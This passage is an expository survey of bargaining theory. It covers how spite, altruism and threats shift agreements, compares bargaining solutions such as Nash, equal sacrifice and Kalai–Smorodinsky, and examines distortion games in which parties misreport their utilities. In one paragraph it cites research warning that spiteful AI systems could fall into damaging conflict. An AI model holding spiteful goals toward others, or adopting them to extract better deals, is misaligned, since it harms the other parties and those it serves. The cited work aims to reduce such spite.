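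In *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, Pollak (2022) shows that altruism of this kind removes some agreements from the frontier and adds none. This holds for any disagreement point and any bargaining solution that picks efficient agreements. Pollak uses the result to explain why spouses with little bargaining power, such as nineteenth-century wives who could not own property, often did better than models of selfish spouses predict. Altruism can therefore protect a target even from a very effective threat.

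### Judging an adopted goal by the original one

The figures above are in money because both parties originally wanted money. If a party adopts a new goal, we should still judge the results by its original goal. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that changing one's goals is usually a disadvantage by this standard, since one then pursues the wrong thing. Such a change can be worthwhile only if other parties respond to it helpfully.

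Judging the results by the adopted goal would make success too easy, because Party 2 could stop caring about its boat and then count the damage as almost no loss. *The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2025) does model people who choose their attitudes by how happy they become as a result. Each person's happiness depends on a material payoff, the happiness of others and a baseline that reflects circumstances such as health. People come to care more about someone if that makes them happier, and spite can arise only if somebody's baseline is negative. The model may explain how attitudes form in a population, but it can't be used to judge whether a party served its earlier interests by changing.

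Caring less about the boat helps party 2 in the negotiation. If party 2 values the damage at 0.5 and party 1 knows it, party 2 gets 5 instead of 3.5, a gain of 1.5 by its original goal. But the boat may be damaged anyway, and party 2 will now spend at most 0.5 to protect it. It would turn down a lock that cost 1 and was certain to prevent damage worth 4 by its original goal.

Party 1 may also refuse to believe that party 2 has changed. As Baumann notes, threats depend on what the threatener believes about the target's goals. Suppose party 1 commits itself to the threat and still expects to get 6.5. The Nash solution for party 2's adopted goal would give party 2 5.25, so the two expectations don't fit within the 10 units. If the talks then fail with probability q, and party 2 otherwise gets its 5.25, it can expect

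5.25(1 − q) − 4q

by its original goal. Without the change it would have had a certain 3.5, so indifference is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.19. Baumann adds that a threatener may punish a target for making itself harder to threaten, and would aim the punishment at something the target originally cared about. This is one reason for Baumann's interest in surrogate goals, which would give threateners something else to aim at.

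Spite can also lead party 1 to act against its original goal. Suppose again that the talks fail with probability p whether or not party 1 makes its binding threat. The threat adds (3 − 8α)/2 to party 1's utility if they agree and subtracts 1 + 4α if they don't. Party 1 therefore makes it when

p < (3 − 8α)/5.

The limit is still 0.6 for a selfish party 1, but it is 0.28 for one with a weight of 0.2 and 0.92 for a spiteful one with a weight of −0.2. The threat gains the spiteful party 1 money only if p is below about 0.66. When p is between about 0.66 and 0.92, it still makes the threat but loses money by doing so, and from about 0.73 to 0.92 it ends up with less money than if it had stayed selfish.

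### When threats are not binding

So far, party 1 could commit to carrying out its threat. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, consider a threatener who can carry out the threat only once and can commit neither to doing harm if the victim refuses to pay nor to refraining if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threatener can't extract any money, so a selfish party 1 gets only 5 in the harm example. Raising the value of the boat from 4 to 8 would make no difference, because party 1 would lose the same amount by carrying out the threat.

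If party 1's goals change so that α is below −1/4, it enjoys party 2's loss of 4 more than it minds paying 1, so it would carry out the threat without any commitment. But it would also like to damage the boat after party 2 has paid. Shavell and Spier find that if the game has a fixed number of periods, the victim pays nothing and the threatener does the harm. A payment in the last period could not prevent the harm, so the victim has no reason to pay then, and the threatener has no reason to wait. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may instead make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off because it expects further payments.

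A selfish threatener can do better if it can divide its threat into small steps. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models an aggressor that can take a visible action that starts a war with some small probability. In one equilibrium, the weaker side keeps paying even though a war would hurt both, and the aggressor may extract the whole surplus. So party 1's threat can be effective without commitment or spite if party 1 can risk the harm a little at a time or, as in the repeated version of the harm example, inflict it repeatedly.

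### When both parties are spiteful

The gain from spite depends on the other party remaining selfish. If only party 2 had a weight of −0.2 on the other's money, it would dislike each payment to party 1 more and would get some satisfaction from what carrying out the threat costs party 1. The agreement would be (5.25, 4.75) instead of the usual (6.5, 3.5). If both parties had the same weight, the two effects would cancel and the agreement would again be (6.5, 3.5).

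In *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, Guha (2016) obtains comparable results when the players take turns making offers. A malicious player gets a positive payoff in every period in which the other player has no share of the good. If only the responding player is malicious, this can cancel or even reverse the usual advantage of making the first offer. In the published version, Guha (2018) reports that when both players are equally malicious, the shares are more equal than they would be without malice.

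Even when mutual spite leaves the agreement unchanged, it can make a breakdown much worse. Suppose each party can give up 1 unit of payoff to inflict a loss of 4 on the other. The parties can bind themselves to agreements but not to threats, and the talks fail one time in ten. Each party can stay selfish or place a weight of −0.3 on the other's payoff, which makes it willing to carry out the harm.

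| Who is spiteful | Agreement | Money after a breakdown | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| party 1 only | (8.23, 1.77) | (−1, −4) | (7.31, 1.19) |
| both | (5, 5) | (−5, −5) | (4, 4) |

Each party expects more money if it adopts spite, whether or not the other does. When both adopt it, each expects 4 instead of 4.5, and the whole loss comes from failed talks.

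Spite may also make failure more likely. If two spiteful parties each lose 10 units from a breakdown compared with an agreement, the loss feels like only 7 because each enjoys the other's loss. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, give this as a reason to expect damaging conflict between spiteful AI systems. Guha (2019), in *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining*, finds that two highly malicious and highly patient players never agree, even if they know the good they are bargaining over will disappear at a deadline.

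### When the parties do not know each other's goals

A party's spite can win it better terms only if its opponent knows or guesses that it is spiteful. If party 2 believes that party 1 is selfish, it has no reason to let party 1 have more than 6.5 units. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system might be offered worse deals if others thought it less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have committed themselves beforehand.

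Uncertainty about goals can also delay an agreement. *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining* (Kohler 2012) models bargaining in which one party may be either selfish or envious, and only that party knows which. The other party uses its offers to find out. The model explains why agreements take time and why players who could secure a large share don't fully exploit their advantage. If the parties in the harm example lose something by waiting, they could therefore end up with less than 10 units between them even if they eventually agree.

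By making a threat, a party may reveal its goals and change how the other party feels about it. Levine found that fixed weights could not account for how people behave when one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can only accept or reject it. Given how often people rejected low offers, proposers should have demanded much more than they did. In Levine's preferred model, people care less about an opponent they believe to be spiteful. When this effect is strongest, each player's weight is the average of both players' underlying weights. If party 1's underlying weight were −0.2 and party 2's were 0, both would have a weight of −0.1, and party 1 would be back at 6.5, gaining nothing from its spite.

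## Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

When the parties' threats determine the disagreement point, a party can gain by becoming more dangerous or by coming to enjoy the damage it does. This follows from monotonicity in the disagreement point, a property that most people would want a bargaining rule to have. Under a monotonic rule, a party's payoff rises when its own disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) found that the best-known solutions have this property. It seems right that a worker with a better offer elsewhere should get a better wage. But since one party's gain along the frontier is the other's loss, a monotonic rule also rewards party 1 for lowering party 2's disagreement payoff.

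### How strongly each rule responds

Monotonic rules can still differ in how far they respond. The equal-sacrifice solution responds unusually little. It picks the frontier agreement at which both parties fall equally far short of their best possible outcomes, so that

m₁ − u₁ = m₂ − u₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the same best outcomes as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The disagreement point matters only because it limits these outcomes. If party 2 can walk away with something, party 1 can't hope for everything.

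The table shows party 1's share in the division example as party 2's disagreement utility falls from 0.3 to −0.3, while party 1's stays at 0.

| Rule | d₂ = 0.3 | d₂ = 0 | d₂ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Nash | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The egalitarian solution responds most to changes in the disagreement payoffs throughout their range. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses strict monotonicity, which requires that a party always lose when the other's disagreement payoff rises, as one of the axioms that single out this solution and its weighted variants. Equal sacrifice fails this requirement because once party 2's disagreement payoff falls to zero, the most party 1 can hope for is already the whole unit, and further harm to party 2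 can't increase it.

These differences depend on the frontier. If the parties can pay each other without limit, each extra unit of harm raises the threatener's best outcome by one unit, so equal sacrifice gives the same result as the other rules in the harm example, (6.5, 3.5). If they can only divide the 10 units, party 1 gains nothing from the threat under equal sacrifice, 0.6 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and still 1.5 under the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

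Equal sacrifice, like the egalitarian solution, compares the parties' utilities directly, so its outcome depends on their units. Doubling party 1's utilities in the division example raises its share from 0.38 to 0.54. Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil (1992), in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems*, point out that the rule can also leave a party worse off than disagreement would. This can't happen with two parties and best outcomes measured as above, but it can with three. Suppose three parties divide a unit worth 10 to each of the first two and 1 to the third. The first two must fall short of their best outcomes by at least 10 in total, so one of them loses at least 5. The rule requires the third to lose as much, but losing more than 1 puts it below its disagreement payoff of 0.

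### Spending on guns

So far, giving threats less weight has only moved money from one party to the other. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) show in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* that when the parties spend real resources on their bargaining positions, giving threats less weight can make both better off.

In their model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each divides its labour between producing guns and butter, and they can't make a binding agreement to limit guns. They then either fight, with the winner taking all the disputed land, or divide it by a bargaining rule they both expected from the start. Guns raise a party's chance of winning and so improve its disagreement payoff, but they leave less labour for butter. Because extra land becomes less useful the more a party has, both would rather take a guaranteed share than gamble on a war.

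When the two parties start with equal resources, every rule gives each of them half of the disputed land. Their guns gain neither party extra land and use up resources that could have made butter. Anbarci and colleagues prove that the parties make the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so both end up with the most butter under equal sacrifice.

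Suppose each party has one unit of labour and no land of its own, and one unit of land is in dispute. Butter output is √(land × labour), and a party's chance of winning a war is its share of all the guns.

| Rule | Labour each spends on guns | Butter each gets |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Nash | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.27 | 0.60 |
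| No guns at all | 0 | 0.71 |

Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proof because it was hard to compare analytically with the others. In their simulations, it resembled the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as it does here.

The mechanism depends on how much land an extra gun wins. Under the egalitarian solution, a gun raises its owner's war payoff and lowers the rival's, and both changes directly increase the owner's claim to land. Making the gun also leaves the owner with less labour, so the owner gains less from any piece of land and needs more of it to keep the two sides' gains equal. The rival therefore gives up land to compensate the owner for part of the labour spent on the gun.

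Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner mainly by making the rival willing to settle for less, which raises the owner's best outcome. This gain is small because the owner already has most of the land in that outcome, and a little more adds hardly any butter. The labour spent on the gun also lowers the owner's best outcome, so the owner's sacrifice looks smaller and the rule gives the owner less land. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the incentive to arm is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

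The result is weaker when the parties differ. In numerical work, Anbarci and colleagues found that when the parties are substantially unequal, there may be no rule that is best for both. They never found a case in which the egalitarian or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was best for both.

Their "guns" can also stand for legal fees or lobbying. They suggest that public statements against using threats, even from governments that keep arming, may help maintain a norm that saves everyone money.

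### Fallbacks that a party would really carry out

Equal sacrifice still gives threats some weight, though less. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the forum writer Diffractor tries to exclude threats from the disagreement point altogether. Diffractor objects to the coco value, which splits the surplus equally after each side has chosen its most effective threat. Under that rule, someone who gains a way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to themselves can demand $500 for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent more harmful weapons.

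The coco value follows from a set of axioms, so a rule that avoids it has to drop one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that a player never does worse by having more options. Nash's theory of threats relies on much the same axiom, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes as the assumption that restricting a player's strategies can't make the game more valuable to that player.

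Diffractor's counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of the driver's, a sensible opponent swerves. If the car does have a wheel, the opponent can reasonably insist that they take turns swerving. Similarly, we might pay someone who can't help harming us but refuse to pay someone who could choose not to.

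Diffractor therefore sets the disagreement point at an equilibrium of the game the parties would play if talks failed. Each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's, regardless of how it affects the bargaining. The parties then choose the actions with the largest total payoff and split the surplus over the fallback equally. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which players may follow a shared random signal such as a traffic light, partly because they are easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

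A game from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows the difference. Player 1 chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The largest total is 8. Player 2's best threat is to play right, and player 1's best reply is bottom, which leaves player 1 behind by 5. If the players can pay each other, the coco value is therefore 1.5 for player 1 and 6.5 for player 2. But if talks failed, player 1 would play bottom, which is better for it whatever player 2 does, and player 2 would play middle, which gives it more than right. The fallback is therefore (3, 3), and splitting the remaining 2 equally gives (4, 4). In the harm example, party 1 would not give up 1 to hurt party 2 after talks had failed, so the rule gives (5, 5).

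Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfying. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the rule doesn't determine which to use as the fallback. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether the others cooperate or fight. Another problem, described in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, is that in some games with several players, every agreement that no group would want to leave makes someone worse off than the Nash equilibrium.

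A commenter on Diffractor's post defended harsh fallbacks, arguing that a player that can choose its whole policy in advance has good reason to choose a harsh one because doing so improves its outcome. The commenter would rather base the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks break down, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid. Another objection was that requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium gives parties an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that harmful actions become part of the equilibrium. The commenter didn't consider this a strong argument, since none of these rules reliably rewards honesty about preferences anyway.

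### Rewards for changing goals

The harm example shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose party 1 adopts a weight of −0.3 on party 2's payoff, which is enough that it would do the harm even after talks fail. The table shows how much money party 1 gets when the parties can only divide the 10 units.

| Rule | Selfish party 1 | Spiteful party 1 | Gain from spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, with threats | 6.5 | 8.23 | 1.73 |
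| Egalitarian, with threats | 6.5 | 7.48 | 0.98 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with threats | 5.6 | 7.02 | 1.42 |
| Equal sacrifice, with threats | 5 | 6.72 | 1.72 |
| Nash, with an equilibrium fallback | 5 | 8.23 | 3.23 |

Equal sacrifice removes all the gain from the selfish party's threat but almost none of the gain from spite. A spiteful party 1 refuses any share below about 2.5 units, which lowers party 2's best outcome, and each unit party 1 gives up counts as a sacrifice of 1.3. The equilibrium fallback nearly doubles the reward for spite compared with Nash's own rule. It excludes threats that party 1 would not want to carry out, but party 1 can get around this by adopting goals that make it want to carry them out.

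Under Nash's rule with threats, party 2 gains 1.5 if it stops caring about its boat. Under equal sacrifice or an equilibrium fallback, a threat from a selfish party 1 has no effect, so party 2 can keep caring about the boat without doing worse in the negotiation.

A later version of Diffractor's proposal limits how much a party can gain from wanting to harm the other. The payoffs are based on a hypothetical in which one party moves first, expecting the other to respond in whatever way is best for itself. The first mover pays the other just enough to choose the response that makes their total payoff largest instead, and keeps the rest. Each party's final payoff is half of the largest possible total, plus half of the difference between what it could keep by moving first and what the other party could. If party 1 inflicts a harm on party 2 that doesn't depend on what party 2 does, at no loss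 to itself, the total and party 2's best payoff fall by the same amount, so the harm doesn't increase what party 1 could keep.

Suppose party 1 comes to value smashing boats at 1.2, so that it gains a net 0.2 from the act. Under an equilibrium fallback, party 1 would then get 7.1 units instead of 5. Under the later version it gets 5.2, because that version adds only the net value party 1 gets from the smashing. Threats that apply only if the target refuses a demand can still gain the threatener more than the net value of carrying them out. Their payoff depends on what the threatener gets from the demand, not on how much harm it could do.

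### Why a favoured party might agree

In the harm example, party 1 loses 1.5 by accepting a rule that ignores its threat. The clear result in the guns model is for equal parties, so it gives party 1 no reason to accept. But if talks sometimes fail, binding threats leave the parties worse off overall, so a party that expects to be on each side of such disputes equally often does better on average without them. This reason doesn't apply to a party that is sure to be the stronger one.

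The parties might also bargain over which rule to use, but in van Damme's game, where each party names a rule, both end up naming Nash's. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, gets the same solution from a game that allows every possible rule and any number of players. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* criticises some features of earlier games of this kind, so the result may depend on the procedure. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that self-interested parties would choose a rule that discounts threats.

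Party 2 could instead refuse to negotiate under threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that rational agents should not give in to coercion, and so should not treat a threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring gains from trade. If party 1 believes that party 2 will hold to this, it will take 5 rather than a breakdown. However, party 1 may have committed first. The parties may also disagree about what counts as coercion, since the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what would have happened by default.

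People may discount the disagreement point even without a formal rule. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave participants randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that both sides could see. The agreements moved only about half as much as theory predicts, whether a participant's own payoff changed or the opponent's did. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain this, but risk aversion could not.

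## Reporting a false utility function

The rules compared so far all take the parties' utility functions as known. In practice, an arbitrator often has only a party's word for how much it dislikes risk or how badly it wants something. A party that understands the rule can gain by lying, just as a buyer can by pretending to be barely interested.

Economists study such lies with a distortion game, a technique that Mordecai Kurz first used in the 1970s in a model of taxation:

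1. Each party reports a utility function, which may differ from its true one.
2. A bargaining solution picks the agreement for the reported functions.
3. Each party judges that agreement by its true function.

### One good and concave reports

When parties divide a single good, everyone knows that each wants more of it, so a party can lie only about the curvature of its utility function. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this case for the Nash solution. They allowed only concave reports, so a party could hide its risk aversion but could not pretend to enjoy gambling.

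Whatever the other party reports, a party gets a larger share by reporting a less concave function, for the reasons given earlier for true utility functions. A straight line is the least concave of all concave functions, so reporting one is always best, which makes it a dominant strategy. When both parties report straight lines, they divide the good equally.

In the division example, party 1 reports x instead of √x, and its share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Its true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707. Party 2's true function is already a straight line, so it has no useful lie to tell, and its utility falls from 0.667 to 0.5. Kıbrıs works through a game of this kind in which each party can report either a straight line or a square root. Party 1's share is then:

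| | Party 2 reports 1 − x | Party 2 reports √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reports x | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Party 1 reports √x | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The outcome is still efficient despite these lies, because every full division of the unit is on the true frontier. But it no longer depends on how risk-averse the parties are. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees this as a bias towards the more risk-averse party, which has more room to lie. That description is fair only if risk aversion should reduce a party's share.

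*Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) covers the case of several goods when everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. Each party then does best to report the least concave function that fits its known ranking. Suppose two parties both rank bundles of a and b units of two goods by the product ab. Party 1's true utility is (ab)^(1/4) and party 2's is (ab)^(1/2). Party 2's function, which doubles when both amounts double, is the least concave function with that ranking. If both parties are honest, party 1 gets a third of each good. If party 1 reports party 2's function instead, it gets half of each, as in the division example.

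The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result for a single good, since it also gives a larger share to a party that reports a less concave utility function. Rules that compare the parties' units of utility are much easier to exploit. If party 2 honestly reports 1 − x, party 1 can report x/9 and get 90% of the good under the egalitarian solution, or report 9x and get all of it under the utilitarian sum. An arbitrator can prevent this by rescaling every report so that the whole good is worth 1, which turns the egalitarian solution into the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

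### Why each party gets at least half of its reported maximum

The Nash solution satisfies midpoint domination, which means each party gets at least half of its largest possible gain, as measured by the utility function it reports. This limits how much one party's lies can hurt the other. Gómez credits Joel Sobel with noticing how much this property matters for distortion games, and uses an argument by Hervé Moulin to prove that the Nash solution satisfies it.

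Suppose the reported utilities are scaled so that each party gets 0 from disagreement and 1 from receiving the whole unit, and let the Nash solution be (v, w). The feasible set lies on or below the line that touches the frontier at (v, w) with slope −w/v. This line meets the horizontal axis at 2v. Party 1's best outcome, (1, 0), is feasible, so 1 ≤ 2v and v is at least 1/2. The same argument with the axes swapped shows that w is also at least 1/2.

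An honest party gets at least half of its true maximum gain, and a liar can't get more than that maximum, so no lie can more than double a party's gain. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same bound for any number of voters with concave utilities who divide a budget by maximizing the Nash product. It also shows that no group of voters can lie so that every member more than doubles its utility. In that setting, no rule can be fair, efficient and completely immune to lying, so a bound of this kind may be the best possible.

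The bound is less useful when the parties start with goods of their own. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) gives an example in which lying can multiply a trader's utility by any factor, although this is mainly because the market has more than one equilibrium.

### When parties can claim to like risk

Gómez sees no reason why a party that is willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. Gómez's version of the game lets a party report any continuous function that increases with its share. If the reported feasible set is convex, the Nash solution determines the division. Otherwise, the parties toss a coin for the whole unit.

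Let a party's claim be the share it reports as worth half as much as the whole unit. Under the Nash solution, each party gets at least its claim, by midpoint domination. In the division example, an honest party 1 claims a quarter, because √(1/4) = 1/2, and an honest party 2 claims a half. These claims leave a quarter of the unit, and the Nash solution gives party 1 a third of it.

If party 2 has reported the function f for its own share, party 1 can leave it with only its claim by reporting 1 − f(1 − x) for party 1's share x. The two reported utilities then always add up to 1, so the frontier is a straight line and the Nash solution gives each party exactly half of its reported maximum. Party 2 could do the same to party 1, so an agreed division can be an equilibrium only if the two parties' claims add up to the whole unit.

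Each party must also like its share at least as much as the coin toss, or it would ruin the agreement on purpose. The coin toss gives each party a true utility of 0.5. Party 1 therefore needs a share of at least 1/4, and party 2 needs at least 1/2. Any share between 1/4 and 1/2 for party 1 can be an equilibrium:

- For party 1 to get 1/2, both parties report straight lines. This is the same outcome as with concave reports.
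- For party 1 to get 1/4, party 1 honestly reports √x, and party 2 pretends to like risk by reporting 1 − √x. Party 2's claim is then three quarters of the unit.

In the second case, if party 2 really liked risk that much, both parties would be honest and neither would have a reason to lie. *Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) calls reports with this property self-optimal and uses them to characterise the efficient equilibria.

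If both parties claim too much, they may not agree on a division at all. Suppose party 1 reports x² and party 2 reports (1 − x)³. Their claims are about 0.71 and 0.79, which add up to more than the whole unit, so they toss the coin, which is worth 0.5 to each. Honest reports would have given them 0.577 and 0.667. Yet neither can gain by changing its report alone. Party 1 could get at most 0.21 of the unit that way, worth only 0.45 to it, and party 2 could get at most 0.29 of the unit.

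Because there are many equilibria, each party gains by reporting first. If party 2 commits first to a claim just below three quarters, party 1's best reply is to accept slightly more than a quarter. If party 1 commits first, it can get almost half. With concave reports, the order doesn't matter, because each party's best report doesn't depend on the other's.

A claim is much like a demand in Nash's demand game, and would be even more like one if incompatible reports left both parties with nothing instead of a coin toss. Neither party would then have a better option than accepting what the other's claim left over, so every division of the unit would be an equilibrium.

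### Several goods and private preferences

When there are several goods and nobody else knows a party's priorities, that party can also lie about which goods it wants most. In the earlier example of a forest and a lake that nobody owns yet, party 1 values each at 6, while party 2 values the forest at 8 and the lake at 4. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Suppose each party reports a linear utility function, so that only the reported value of the forest relative to the lake affects the Nash solution.

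| Party 1's reported ratio | Party 2's reported ratio | What party 1 gets | True utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 2 (true) | the lake | 6, 8 |
| 1.9 | 2 (true) | the lake and 0.24 of the forest | 7.4, 6.1 |
| 3 | 2 (true) | three quarters of the forest | 4.5, 6 |
| 2 | 1 | the forest | 6, 4 |

In the second row, party 1 pretends to want the forest almost as much as party 2 does, so it gets a piece of the forest as compensation for giving up the rest. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) finds the same kind of lie profitable under an egalitarian rule. A party exaggerates the value of what it gives up and plays down the value of what it gets, a familiar tactic in haggling.

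Unlike lies about curvature, these lies can waste part of the gains. In the third row, party 1 distorts its report too much, gets mostly the wrong good, and leaves both parties worse off than honesty would. In the last row, each party reports the other's true priorities as its own, and party 2 loses half its utility while party 1 gains nothing. Here, no single report is best regardless of what the other party reports, so each party needs a good guess about the other's report.

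Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that some equilibria of this game have attractive properties. In a constrained market allocation, each party starts with half of every good and trades at some set of fixed prices. Each gets the best bundle it can afford, without asking for more of any good than exists. Sobel proved that every constrained market allocation for the parties' true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game under a class of solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

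This is because each party's report sets prices for the other. Suppose party 2 reports that the forest is worth twice as much as the lake. By midpoint domination, party 2 must get at least half of the total value at those prices. Party 1 can therefore get only bundles that cost no more than the other half, which are the bundles it could buy if it owned half of each good and could trade at those prices. If both parties report the same ratio, all divisions that give each party half of the value are equally good according to the reports. The parties can then use the tie-breaking rules that Sobel's game allows them to name, and each gets the bundle it truly likes best among those it can afford.

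In the example, the shared ratio can be anything from 1 to 2. At a ratio of 1, party 1 gets the lake and party 2 gets the forest, as they would if both were honest. At a ratio of 2, party 1 also gets a quarter of the forest, and the true utilities are 7.5 and 6. Every outcome in this range is on the true frontier. Neither party would prefer the other's bundle, because it could have bought that bundle instead.

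The same allocations appear under different rules. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) obtained them for any number of parties under a rule that rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. In *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, Lahiri showed that equal-income market allocations are also equilibria when the rule picks allocations that are fair according to the reported utility functions.

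These results are weaker than the one for concave reports of a single good, because a distortion game with several goods can have other equilibria. Gómez notes that Sobel found an ordinary example of this with nonlinear reports, and that economists had fully described the equilibrium outcomes only for linear reports. But lying does limited damage if an arbitrator accepts only linear reports. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) studies a market in which buyers with fixed budgets report linear values. The market's allocation is the one with the largest Nash product for those reports. In equilibrium, lying reduces Nash welfare, a kind of average based on the product of the buyers' utilities, by at most a factor of two.

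### Trade and public goods

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended Sobel's result to parties that already own goods and keep them if the talks fail. Suppose party 1 owns the forest and party 2 owns the lake, with the same true values as before. If both are honest, the Nash solution has party 1 trade three quarters of the forest for the lake. If they lie, party 1 may give up anything from half of the forest to all of it. Party 1 gains 3 and party 2 gains nothing if party 1 gives up half, while party 1 gains nothing and party 2 gains 4 if party 1 gives up all of it.

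The proof requires only that, according to the reported utilities, the rule picks efficient agreements and never leaves a party worse off than keeping what it owns. With two parties, the equilibrium outcomes when both report linear utilities are then exactly the constrained market allocations from their original holdings. With more parties, Kıbrıs also requires interiority, meaning that a party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks at least one good.

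Efficiency is harder to preserve when the parties decide how much of a public good, such as a shared flood barrier, to pay for. Both would use the whole barrier, so each has a reason to understate its value and let the other pay. In the ideal arrangement, called a Lindahl allocation, each party pays its own price per unit, the two prices add up to the cost, and both want the same amount at those prices. Kıbrıs proves that every constrained Lindahl allocation is an equilibrium outcome. If the parties' true preferences satisfy interiority, equilibria with linear reports produce no other outcomes.

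Without interiority, the parties can fail to build a barrier that would benefit both. Suppose each unit of the barrier costs 1 and is truly worth 0.6 to each party, but both report a value of only 0.3. The reported values total less than the cost, so the barrier doesn't appear worth building. Party 1 could raise its report, but party 2 would still pay no more than 0.3 per unit, so party 1 would have to pay at least 0.7 for something worth 0.6 to it. Party 2 is in the same position. Neither can gain by changing its report alone, although both would gain 0.1 per unit if they built the barrier and split the cost equally. Interiority rules this out because it implies that a party with none of the public good would accept almost any price for the first small amount.

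Kıbrıs also constructs an inefficient case in which the parties do produce the public good. They produce 0.7 units of it and party 1 keeps 0.3 units of the private good, but both would be better off if party 1 contributed more to the public good. The rule in that example gives all the bargaining power to one party or the other depending on whether party 1's report is above a cutoff. Few arbitrators would adopt such a rule. The flood barrier case is more worrying because it can arise under any continuous rule with the two properties above.

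### Limits on reports matter more than the choice of rule

When both parties are honest, the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions affects how much of the unit party 1 gets. When they lie, it no longer does, because the solutions differ only in how they divide what the parties' claims leave over, and in equilibrium the claims leave nothing. Party 1's share of the unit in the division example then depends on which reports the arbitrator accepts and on what happens when they conflict:

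| Reports allowed | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Honest only | 1/3 | 0.38 |
| Any concave function | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any increasing function, with a coin toss if reports conflict | 1/4 to 1/2, or the coin toss | 1/4 to 1/2, or the coin toss |
| Any increasing function, with nothing for either party if reports conflict | any share, or nothing | any share, or nothing |

*Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (Vartiainen, 2006) shows that an arbitrator cannot guarantee the agreement picked by a single efficient and symmetric solution, even with a cleverer procedure than asking for utility functions. This holds for the equilibria of any procedure in which the parties act simultaneously, if they could have any increasing utility functions and only they know which.

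Suppose a procedure did lead to the Nash solution, and consider an equilibrium that gives two risk-neutral parties half each. In this equilibrium, party 1 cannot get an expected share above half by changing its strategy. Now let party 1 be risk-averse instead, with utility √x. It likes any share or lottery it could get by deviating no better than a certain half, so it still has no reason to deviate. The old strategies therefore remain an equilibrium and still give party 1 half, but the Nash solution now gives it a third.

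Any procedure must allow a range of outcomes. Vartiainen proves that the smallest possible range contains every efficient outcome that both parties like at least as much as a coin toss for the whole unit. In the division example, party 1's share can again be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2.

The choice of rule can matter again if the parties move in turns. Vartiainen reports that a sufficiently complex sequential procedure can implement practically any bargaining solution if the parties know each other's true utility functions, even though the arbitrator doesn't. That assumption may be realistic for long-standing business partners, but hardly for strangers. An arbitrator may also know enough to rule out some utility functions, which makes Vartiainen's negative result less severe.

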